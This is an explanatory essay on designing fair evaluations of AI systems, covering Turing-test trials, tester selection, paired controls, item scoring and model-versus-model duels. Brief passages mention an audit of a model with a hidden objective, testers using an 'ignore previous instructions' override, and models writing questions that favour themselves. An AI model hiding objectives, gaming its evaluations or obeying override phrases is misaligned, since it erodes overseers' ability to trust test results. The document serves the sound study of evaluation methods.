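| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | not tested |
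| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona made the largest difference. With the same students, GPT-4.5 beat the human in 69% of games with the persona and 28% without it. A friendly challenger could include the persona and a hostile one could leave it out, and both could truthfully say they had tested GPT-4.5.

Jones and Bergen picked the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. They then tested the winning combinations in new games, so luck in the earlier study doesn't inflate the scores. But the scores are for a well-chosen prompt, and the models may do worse with an average one.

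Students did better than online workers against every machine both groups faced. Llama with the persona was picked as the human in 45% of the students' games, which is close to chance, but in 65% of the workers' games. The students were talking to fellow students and could ask about campus life, and they also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. The hidden humans also differed between the two groups, and the prompts differed slightly, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the testers' skill.

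Jones and Bergen passed a machine unless testers picked it significantly less than half the time. This rule is easier to meet in a small trial. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of 76 games against online workers, or 42%, which isn't significantly below 50%. With the same percentage in 380 games, it would have failed. A challenger can therefore help a weak machine pass by recruiting fewer testers.

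ELIZA served as a check on whether the testers were just guessing. They usually spotted it, so not all of them were, but this shows only that they could detect a very weak machine. They still took ELIZA for the human in 23% of the five-minute games, which Rahimov and colleagues see as a sign of a poor test. Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants got no bonus for being right and may have been confused by playing both roles.

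GPT-4.5's result with the persona doesn't depend on the lenient rule, because testers picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Over both groups, it won 73% of its games. It was very convincing, but this doesn't show that testers couldn't distinguish it from a person, since reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine correctly 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that testers compare each party with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than many people do.

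### Do longer sessions help?

The evidence that more time helps testers is mixed, although it does give a machine more chances to make a mistake. Llama's share of wins against online workers fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute ones, but a drop of that size could be chance. Within the 15-minute trial, testers who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and reported a far higher detection rate, but their model, prompts and people were also different.

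A longer conversation probably doesn't help a tester much if they can't ask questions. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) read finished group discussions and tried to pick out the one that people had written. Length had no significant effect, and they did little better than chance on discussions of 16 posts, possibly because they lost concentration. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a trial with spoken conversations, also found no significant effect of length.

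A clearer experiment used AI models as testers and varied only the number of turns. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), one model imitates another, and the tester has to detect the imitation. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude detected it 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. But Ministral, a weaker model, almost always misjudged imitators, however many turns it had. This suggests that longer sessions mainly help testers who know what to look for, though the same may not hold for people.

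### Expert testers

Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between a tester's accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. They didn't recruit experts, though, so we can't infer from their results how well experts would do. Testers who typed nonsense or other strange messages, or who told the hidden party to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate. Few people tried this, while 61% of games involved small talk. The unusual messages may have exposed the machines, or the people who thought of them may have been better testers anyway.

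An average over ordinary testers can hide a small group who are very good. Suppose one tester in ten identifies the machine 95% of the time and the rest guess. Their overall accuracy would be 54.5%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance in a trial of 150 games, so the machine would pass. That result would support the claim that most people can't tell the difference, but not that nobody can.

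A challenger who replaces people with AI testers to save money may also make the test easier for a machine to pass. In the group conversations of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people distinguished humans from machines with 72% accuracy, and AI testers with 47%. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots detected only three AI participants in 98 tests.

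### Coaching the hidden human

The person competing with the machine also affects the score, but there is no agreement on what that person should do. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Hill asks whether they may lie, refuse personal questions or dismiss a puzzle as silly, and whether they can win or lose. If these rules differ between trials, the scores aren't comparable.

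A hidden human who wants the tester to succeed makes the test harder for the machine. Rahimov and colleagues paid the hidden human a bonus when the tester was right, which may account for part of the rise in accuracy. Coaching could also teach hidden humans to mention things a machine is unlikely to know, such as that day's lunch at a cafeteria the tester also uses.

Hidden humans can also help the machine. Rahimov and colleagues say that in an earlier online game with unclear instructions, some people tried to answer as an AI would. Even people who answer naturally can be mistaken for machines. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?*, testers judged people to be human only 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The highest rates for a machine were 38% in English and 37% in Chinese.

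Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. None of these trials changed only the coaching, so we don't know how large its effect is.

### Four ways to appoint a tester

Suppose three testers could look for a serious fault in a system, and there is a 50% chance that the fault exists. The lenient tester misses most faults but never raises a false alarm, while the strict tester finds most faults but often reports a fault in a sound system.

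| Tester | Faulty systems caught | Sound systems condemned | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 14% | 69% |

If the tested party chooses, it will pick the lenient tester, and a clean report will be weak evidence. A hostile challenger will pick the strict one, and nearly a third of the bad reports will be wrong. This can happen even when both testers are honest. A reader who knows who chose the tester can partly correct for this by giving more weight to a bad report from the lenient tester or a clean report from the strict one.

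Choosing the tester at random removes this influence but leaves the result to chance. On average, a tester drawn from these three will catch 60% of faulty systems and fail 17% of sound ones, but any single system may get the lenient or the strict tester. Using several testers for each system would reduce the role of chance. If one side decides who is on the list, or if every qualified tester is lenient, a random choice will reproduce the same bias.

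Choosing testers at random doesn't remove their other interests. In Gujarat, auditors in the new system could also work for plants that chose their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency was still useful to them. This may be one reason some false reporting continued.

With a mutual veto, each side removes the tester it likes least. Here, the tested party removes the strict tester and the challenger removes the lenient one, which leaves the moderate. The method favors whichever side knows more about the candidates, and it can exclude a very skilled tester just because the tested party fears them. A side with unlimited vetoes can reject candidates until it gets the one it wants.

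A mutual veto also protects only those who take part. If a supplier and a buyer both want a product to pass quickly, they will both strike out the stricter testers, and the lenient one will remain. Others whom the product might harm would be better protected if they took part in the choice or if the tester were picked at random.

### Outside evaluators of AI models

An AI company that picks its outside evaluator, pays the fee and can go elsewhere for its next model has the same influence over that evaluator as a Gujarat plant has over its auditor under the usual system. If the company also decides what the evaluator may inspect, it can limit what the evaluator finds without choosing a lenient one. In the Anthropic-led audit described earlier, the one team that missed the hidden objective could only send messages to the model.

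To judge such a report, readers need to know who chose the evaluator and from what list, who paid, and whether the company could edit the findings or block their publication. They also need to know whether anyone else repeated some of the tests. They can't learn any of this from a statement that the evaluator was "independent", since the auditors in Gujarat were separate firms too.

A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat package for AI by drawing evaluators from a qualified list and paying them from a common fund at a rate that covers the work. The repeat checks would be harder to copy. A second agency can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but a second team that finds no fault in a model may have missed the same fault as the first. Duflo and colleagues mention the theoretical alternative of changing something at random to see whether the inspector reports it. For an AI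 model, that would mean planting a fault, and part of the evaluator's pay could depend on finding it.

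## What does giving the same test to a control show?

A score of 66% can mean that a system is weak, that the test is hard or that some of the answer keys are wrong. Giving the same items to a control, such as a person or an older system, helps separate these explanations, because the control will usually fail hard or faulty items too. But the comparison can mislead if the system and the control take the test under different conditions, and it can't correct for a challenger picking items because the system failed them.

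### How to run a paired test

1. Choose the items and the marking rule without looking at how either side performs on them.
2. Give both sides the same instructions, practice, time and tools.
3. Mark all the answers by the same rule, preferably with a judge who doesn't know which side wrote them.
4. Record, for each item, whether both sides passed, only the system, only the control, or neither.
5. Compare the two sides on the items where their results differ.

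*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, asks evaluators to give both the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires evaluators to state at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. It warns that a careless test can underestimate people as easily as models, for instance if the participants have little motivation.

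Suppose a system and a control each answer the same 200 items:

| | Control passes | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| System passes | 120 | 12 |
| System fails | 30 | 38 |

The system passes 132 items (66%) and the control passes 150 (75%). The nine-point gap comes entirely from the 42 items on which they differ. The control alone passes 30 of them and the system alone passes 12. The other 158 items give no information about which is better, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains in describing McNemar's test, the usual method for comparing paired pass/fail results.

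If the two sides were equally good, each of the 42 items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

2 × Σ C(42, *k*) / 2^42, summed from *k* = 0 to 12,

which is about 0.8%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as two separate samples would give the gap a standard error of 4.5 points, but with pairing it is only 3.2. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish language model with the same method, attributes the extra power to controlling for the difficulty of the items.

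A test can't show much when the two sides' results differ on only a few items, even if the gap looks large. Five differing items would all favour the same side by luck 6% of the time. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models were 14.3 points apart on one set of German questions, but a gap at least that large would occur by luck 39% of the time. Those figures fit a set of 28 questions with 12 differing results, split eight to four. *PriorProof* (2026) compares a measure of how novel a mathematical proof is with a language model's judgement. The model alone was right on 15 pairs of proofs and the measure alone on eight, a split at least as uneven as luck would produce 21% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact calculation too cautious and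 prefer a version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. That would lower the 21% to about 15%, which is still weak evidence.

The table also helps sort the system's failures. In the example, the system failed 68 items, and the control failed 38 of them too. Some of those 38 may be faulty and others just hard, and only inspection can show which. The 30 that the control passed are better evidence of a weakness in the system. The table also includes the 12 items that only the system passed, which a list of its failures would omit.

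Sometimes a control shows that 100% is the wrong standard. BLiMP is a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reports that GPT-2, an early language model, preferred the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs. An individual person agrees with the answer key on an estimated 88.6% of pairs, so GPT-2 scored about seven points below a person.

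### The missing practice sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", even though two singular nouns, "man" and "cabinet", are closer to it. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that a large version of GPT-2 handled shorter nested sentences almost perfectly but fell below chance when the sentences included an added three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet". They concluded that models of this type have a fundamental limit in handling long nested sentences.

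In the group's earlier experiment, the human participants received instructions, example sentences and feedback before the test, while the language models received none of these. Lampinen (2023) gave a model called Chinchilla several example sentences before each test sentence, to match the human practice more closely. As Millière recounts, Chinchilla then did better than the people even in the hardest condition. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people performed close to chance on the first few difficult sentences they met, even after their training.

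Chinchilla is more capable than GPT-2, so practice wasn't the only difference from the earlier experiment. But size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2 and had failed to beat chance in the same condition. Example sentences are also only roughly equivalent to training with feedback. Even so, the earlier comparison was unfair to the models, and the reanalysis suggests that people given no practice might have looked deficient too.

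### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains such cases with a distinction from linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A baby who drops a toy may know that unsupported objects fall but lack the muscle control to hold on. Psychologists test for this knowledge by showing babies objects that seem to float, and babies stare longer at these than at objects resting on a surface.

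Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each.

Some image recognition systems mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that people can't see. But the systems receive the exact digital file, while people look at a screen, and some of the changes are too small for an ordinary display to show. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool several systems after the picture had passed through a simulated human retina. These altered cats also looked more like dogs to people, at least when shown briefly.

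Machines can also face limits that people don't. One system labeled a picture of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Both experiments reduced a difference that had seemed to show that machines see fundamentally differently from people.

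Other differences remain under a fairer test. Kim and colleagues trained nine image recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight could not explain why people did better, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and the shapes did not obviously favour people. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep, though only for networks of the kind tested. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later disputed the suggestion that visual reasoning tasks require feedback within the network.

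### The same question can be harder for one side

Giving a system and a control the same wording doesn't guarantee that they face an equal test. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe *auxiliary task demands*, things a test requires beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. They warn against concluding from a failed test alone that a model lacks the ability.

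One of their examples is a letter-string analogy. If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

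There was a similar dispute about grammar. Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models' accuracy was low, and unlike the human controls they tended to say yes. Hu and colleagues put the same sentences in pairs and checked which one each model gave a higher probability. The models were then at or near perfect accuracy on most constructions, apart from deeply nested sentences, on which people were also close to chance. Critics objected that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, so the models and the people were no longer taking the same test. Hu and colleagues' method is better for finding out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, but Dentella and colleagues' is better for predicting whether it will answer a user's question about grammar correctly.

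Equal time is also hard to define, since giving a model and a person ten seconds each doesn't make their conditions equal. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it after writing out its working, much as a student may need pen and paper. An evaluator can report the model's score at several computing budgets instead of relying on one arbitrary limit.

These explanations can be used to excuse any failure. If someone blames a model's poor analogies on trouble with counting, an evaluator should test that separately, for example by giving both the model and the control a counting tool and seeing whether the gap between their scores closes. Even if it does, a buyer who will use the model without the tool still needs to know its lower score without it.

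### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also match a control without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In "The girls persuaded the boy to behave himself", "himself" refers to the nearest noun, "boy". In "The boy promised the girls to behave himself", it refers to the more distant noun, again "boy". Lee and Schuster tested GPT-2 on both structures. Millière reports that it was almost perfect on the "persuaded" sentences but at chance on the "promised" ones, because it kept matching the pronoun to the nearest noun.

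If a test had included only the "persuaded" sentences, GPT-2 and a human control would have passed nearly all of them, and the paired table would have shown no difference. Adding more people wouldn't help, because the evaluator needs items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Millière and Rathkopf also caution against dismissing a model's method just because people don't use it. A model can add if it gets new sums right, even by an unfamiliar procedure, but not if it has only memorised a list of sums.

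### Which people should serve as the control?

A friendly challenger can make a system look good by choosing a weak control. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with physicians' answers on Reddit. Raters called 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. Collins argues that in such comparisons the human's mediocrity is often more striking than the AI's skill. The result is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would compare with a doctor seeing a patient.

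A hostile challenger can do the reverse by comparing a system with an ideal person. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and argues that researchers examine the machine's performance much more critically than how the human control was chosen and scored. The right control depends on the claim. Randomly chosen adults are a suitable control for a claim about ordinary people, but a claim about replacing specialists needs specialists working under their usual conditions.

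### Separating hard items from bad ones

By testing many people and many models, an evaluator can estimate the properties of each question instead of just counting passes. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for this called AdvScore. It is meant to be high for questions that skilled people can answer and models can't, and low for questions that are ambiguous or badly written.

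AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that person or model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γj*(*βi* − *θj*))),

where *βi* is the skill of the person or model, *θj* is the difficulty of the question, and *γj* is how strongly skill affects the result. Suppose a question has difficulty 0, skilled people have skill 1, and skilled models have skill −0.5. If *γ* is 2, people have an 88% chance of answering and models 27%, a margin of 61 points. If *γ* is 0, as it might be for a question like "What is the capital of Georgia?" when either Atlanta or Tbilisi could be meant, both have a 50% chance and the margin disappears. The margin is also close to zero if the question is so difficult that nobody can answer it.

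The score for a question is

AdvScore = *μ*(1 + *κ*) / (1 + *δ*).

Here *μ* is the margin between skilled people and skilled models, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The bonus *κ* is for questions that distinguish well between levels of skill, and its formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−*γ*). The discount *δ* measures how much the predicted chances of success vary among human experts, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity.

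They applied the score to four sets of questions that were supposed to be hard for models. AdvQA and TrickMe contain trivia questions, FM2 contains claims to label true or false, and Bamboogle contains general knowledge questions that take two steps to answer.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin *μ* | Bonus *κ* | Discount *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
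| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The negative scores mean that skilled models did better than skilled people. TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020 but declined sharply by 2024, while FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. The ten models included GPT-4 and Llama 3 but nothing newer, so people may since have lost their advantage even on AdvQA.

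Part of the gap between the two datasets could also reflect who took the test, because AdvQA's answers came partly from teams of three or four trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from online workers. AdvQA also had an advantage by design, because its writers could see models' answers as they worked and competed for prizes based on AdvScore. The number of human responses is unclear, since the abstract of Sung and colleagues' paper reports 9,347 in total, but the main text reports 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

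The discount doesn't work quite as its description suggests. If a question is so ambiguous that *γ* is 0, the formula gives every expert the same 50% chance, so *δ* is also 0 and there is no discount. The discount is largest for questions that separate stronger experts from weaker ones, and those questions may be fair. It has little effect in practice, since the averages in the table lower the scores by at most about 10%. The margin provides most of the protection against bad questions.

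AdvScore can also conflict with the raw results. When asked for the founding date of the university where scientists discovered plutonium, 45% of people and 17% of models answered correctly, but the question scored −0.365. Sung and colleagues attribute such cases to a low margin or high ambiguity. Ambiguity can't explain the minus sign, because *δ* only makes a score smaller. The margin must have been about −0.21. That could happen if the best models did well while weak ones pulled down the models' average, or if the statistical model fits this question badly. An evaluator should therefore read questions with surprising scores before keeping or deleting them.

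### Matched pairs of job applicants

Researchers who study discrimination have used paired tests for decades. In an *audit study*, they send two similarly qualified applicants from different groups, such as one black and one white, to the same employer. The results form the same kind of two-by-two table, with interview invitations in place of correct answers.

Heckman and Siegelman (1993) argued that the way researchers choose, match and coach the pairs can create or hide a difference. Two applicants with the same CV may still differ in confidence or manner, and an applicant who expects discrimination may behave differently at the interview. Neumark (2010) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that researchers can meet many of these objections with *correspondence studies*, in which they send fictitious written applications and can make the qualifications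 on paper identical.

Heckman and Siegelman raised another objection, which also applies to tests that use written applications. Even if two groups have the same average ability, an employer may believe that ability varies more in one of them. Suppose the employer applies one standard to everybody, and the qualities a CV doesn't show follow a bell curve with an average of 0 in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The table shows the chance that an applicant meets the standard.

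| Quality of the CV | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One point below the standard | 16% | 25% |
| Exactly at the standard | 50% | 50% |
| One point above the standard | 84% | 75% |

If invitations follow these chances, a researcher who sends only weak CVs will find a preference for group B, and one who sends only strong CVs will find a preference for group A. So a challenger could get either result by choosing the quality of the CVs. The employer does treat the applicants differently, which economists would call statistical discrimination, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the employer sets a higher standard for one group.

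Neumark proposes a correction that works if the study includes CVs of different quality. In the example, moving from the weak CV to the strong one shifts group A's invitation rate by 2 standard deviations on the bell curve, from −1 to +1, but shifts group B's by only 1.33. The ratio of these shifts is 1.5, so group B's spread is 1.5 times group A's. After multiplying group B's positions by 1.5, the researcher finds no difference in the standard. This assumes that employers value the same improvement in a CV equally in both groups. If they don't, the researcher will mistake that difference for a difference in spread.

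The objection also applies to comparisons between people and AI systems. If a system's performance varies more from item to item than the control's, the system can look better than the control on a hard test and worse on an easy one, even if both have the same average ability. Testing both at several levels of difficulty would reveal this.

### When the challenger picked the items against one side

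A control can show that the selected items are answerable, but the selection may still be unfair. In the table of 200 items, the system failed 68. A hostile challenger who keeps only those 68 items can report that the control passed 30 of them and the system passed none. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about two in a billion.

A friendly challenger can keep only the 50 items that the control failed. The system passes 12 of these and the control passes none, a result to which the coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 0.05%. Both tests use genuine items from the same table under identical conditions, yet they favour opposite sides. The calculation fails because it assumes that each item on which the two sides differ could have favoured either one, but each selection removed every item that favoured one side. Deleting only the 120 items that both sides passed would make the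 test harder without this problem, because all 42 differing items would remain.

Selection can also mislead researchers who don't want to favour either side. Firestone describes an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues tested how small a piece of a picture can be before it becomes unrecognisable. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch was slightly smaller, while the networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on discrete features in a way that the networks don't.

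People and networks had seen the same patches, but the researchers had found those patches by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the experiment with patches found by testing a network, and the network's accuracy fell as sharply as people's had. The sudden drop was therefore not unique to people, although people and networks still relied on different parts of the picture.

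## When should a failure count against the system?

An evaluator can restrain a hostile challenger by refusing to count some failures. For example, a failure might count only if the challenger can solve the item, or only if a control can. Either rule would have excluded the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. But these rules can favour one side or excuse real faults, and small changes in their wording can determine whether a system passes.

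### A duel in Venice

In early 1535 the Venetian arithmetician Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of commercial arithmetic, to a mathematical duel. As History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)* recounts, each man wrote thirty problems for the other and left them with a notary. Whoever solved more within forty or fifty days would win, and each man would pay for a lavish dinner for every problem he failed to solve. Tartaglia solved all thirty in about two hours, and Fior solved none.

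By custom, a contestant could not pose a problem he couldn't solve himself. Without this rule, either man could have filled his list with problems nobody could answer. Another mathematician, Zuanne da Coi, had tried to intimidate Tartaglia in this way five years earlier.

Fior apparently kept to the rule but set a very narrow test. Katscher, writing for the Mathematical Association of America, explains that Fior's teacher, Scipione dal Ferro, had found how to solve equations of the type *x*³ + *px* = *q* but never published the method. All thirty of Fior's problems were of this type. In one, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, the solver must find a number that makes six when added to its cube root. In another, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats, at a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If *y* is the cube root, these become *y*³ + *y* = 6 and *y*³ + *y* = 500.

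A challenger who can solve every item can still choose items that represent almost none of the subject. By Tartaglia's account, he and Fior had agreed that all the problems would be of different kinds, and he discovered the general rule for Fior's equations only eight days before the sealed problems were due for collection. Without it he would probably have failed all thirty, and Fior would have looked like the better mathematician because he knew one secret rule.

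The meaning of "able to solve" is also unclear. After a later contest, in 1548, Tartaglia complained that his opponent Ferrari had posed a problem without knowing how to solve it "by a general rule". A challenger can know the answer to a problem without having any way to find it, by choosing the answer first and building the problem around it. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask someone else for the factors.

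### The Token Games

Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, turned the duel into a test for language models. In each round, one model is the proposer and writes a puzzle in the form of a short computer program. The program takes an input and returns true or false, and the other model, the solver, has to find an input that makes it return true. The proposer also submits a solution, which the solver can't see. The round goes as follows:

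1. A computer runs the puzzle on the proposer's solution. If the result isn't true, the proposer forfeits the round and the solver gets a point.
2. If the proposer's solution works, the solver receives the puzzle and tries to solve it.
3. If the solver fails, the proposer gets a point. If the solver succeeds, the round is a draw.

The researchers entered 18 models, counting two that ran at a low-effort setting as separate entrants. Each pair met six times, which made 918 duels. Each duel had 14 rounds, and the models took turns proposing a puzzle, which made 12,852 puzzles. The researchers calculated ratings with the same formula that Chatbot Arena uses.

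The rule catches impossible puzzles without anyone judging whether they are fair. In one case, Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle with negative zero as the intended answer. The puzzle divided by its input, and Python treats any division by zero as an error, so no input could work and Grok forfeited the round.

Proposers forfeited 28.2% of all puzzles, their opponents solved 55.6%, and only 16.3% counted as failures by the opponent. The researchers also asked each model to solve its own puzzles again without its notes. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, includes only the wins in which the proposer solved its own puzzle again.

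| Proposer | Forfeited | Opponent solved it | Opponent failed | Opponent failed, and proposer solved it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 52% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 56% | 34% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 68% | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 66% | 24% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| All 18 models | 28% | 56% | 16% | 13% |

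Henniger and Poesia report that either the opponent or the proposer working without its notes solved 95% of the valid puzzles. But the opponent solved most of those, so they never counted as failures. Of the 2,090 puzzles that did count, proposers could solve only about 77% again without their notes. In the remaining cases, the opponent lost a point for failing a puzzle that the proposer couldn't solve without its notes either.

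Some of these puzzles may be like the multiplied primes. One six-line puzzle by GPT-5.4 hid the task of finding a factor of a huge number, which is easy to set if you start from the factor. Such a puzzle fairly tests whether a system can find factors, but it doesn't show that the proposer is better at finding them. If the rule had required proposers to solve their puzzles again, Claude Opus 4.8 would have lost more than a third of its wins, though the top four proposers would have kept their order.

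The ratings also penalize forfeits, so they don't measure solving ability alone. GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 89% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-best result, but ranked only 14th overall because it forfeited two-thirds of its own puzzles. For someone who wants a model to solve problems, the share of valid puzzles it solved is a better measure than the overall rating.

A condition on the proposer also can't prevent mistakes in grading the solver's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer to one puzzle but enclosed it in formatting marks, so the computer rejected it and the proposer got the point.

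The ratings agree fairly well with other tests. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), 0.77 with both GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and TextQuests (text adventure games), 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. Each figure is based on only 13 to 17 models, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Humanity's Last Exam runs from 0.26 to 0.91. Henniger and Poesia write that all 15 correlations they tested remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, a strict allowance for running many tests, but in their appendix five of the corrected p-values are above the usual 5% threshold. All 15 correlations pass a less strict correction.

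The correlations suggest that the duels measure something similar to the other tests, but not that the individual failures were fair. Some models had specialities, as Fior did. GPT-5.5 wrote all the puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse. The researchers also gave the valid puzzles to the same three solvers outside the duels. Ranking the proposers by the solvers' average failure rates gave almost exactly the same order as the duels, with a correlation of 0.99. The strongest proposers' puzzles were therefore hard for models in general, but they could still have tested only a narrow skill.

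### Scoring the challenger on its own items

Requiring a challenger to be able to solve its own items becomes unfair if its answers to them also count towards its score. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models write multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code would output. Every model answered all the questions, including its own. The researchers then kept a question only if the model that wrote it usually answered it correctly. One model had no questions left. Of the other five, four did best on their own questions and the fifth came close.

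Gould and colleagues conclude that models can write questions that favour themselves. But keeping only the questions that the model who wrote them answered correctly would favour that model anyway, just as keeping only the questions a system got wrong counts against that system. The Token Games avoids this problem by giving proposers no points for solving their own puzzles.

### MathDuels

A program can check whether an answer meets the stated conditions, but not whether a question in ordinary mathematical language has one clear answer. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model, the verifier, to check the question itself.

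The researchers had 19 models write 30 problems each, spread over six areas of mathematics. Each model wrote its own instructions for producing a hard problem, followed them, and then made the problem harder. All the other models tried to solve it, and software compared their answers with the original one. If any answer differed, the verifier received the problem and all the answers, along with the solvers' working. It decided whether the problem had a unique, well-defined solution. If not, the researchers dropped the problem. Otherwise the verifier picked the correct answer from those submitted, and this became the new answer key.

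The verifier removed 11 of the 570 problems. Each of the other 559 had 18 possible solvers, which gave 10,062 attempts. All 18 solvers solved the same 39% of the valid problems, so those problems did not help distinguish one solver from another.

Xu and colleagues estimated the skill of each solver and the difficulty of each problem with a simpler version of the formula behind AdvScore, one that assumes skill matters equally on every problem. Each model's author rating is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote, and its overall rating is the average of its author and solver ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems.

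An author might look good just by answering its own problems wrongly, since other models would then seem to fail. Correcting the answer key removes most of this benefit. In the author's rating, a problem it answered wrongly also counts as no harder than the average difficulty of the problems it answered correctly. If that average is 1,400, a wrongly answered problem with a difficulty of 2,000 counts as 1,400.

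This limits what an author in MathDuels can gain from a mistake but doesn't penalize the mistake, and the author also loses nothing when a badly worded problem is dropped. In The Token Games, a mistake gives the opponent a point. Suppose a proposer has a 60% chance of solving its own puzzle, and the opponent would fail a valid version half the time. The proposer would gain 0.3 points on average and give the opponent 0.4, so it would do better with a safer puzzle. The Token Games may therefore discourage some hard puzzles. An author in MathDuels could take the same risk without losing anything for the mistake itself, which may encourage careless problems.

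MathDuels' rejection rate was 2% and the other protocol's was 28%, but this difference doesn't show that MathDuels had better problems. MathDuels corrects wrong answer keys instead of rejecting the problem, and its verifier doesn't check problems on which every solver agreed with the author.

### Can a contestant be the verifier?

The verifier in MathDuels was GPT-5.4, which was also the best solver among the contestants. If it misreads a problem the same way in both roles, it will mark its own wrong answer as correct and the right answers as wrong. It also can't pick an answer that no model submitted. These risks are greatest for the hardest problems, where accurate verification matters most for a strong author.

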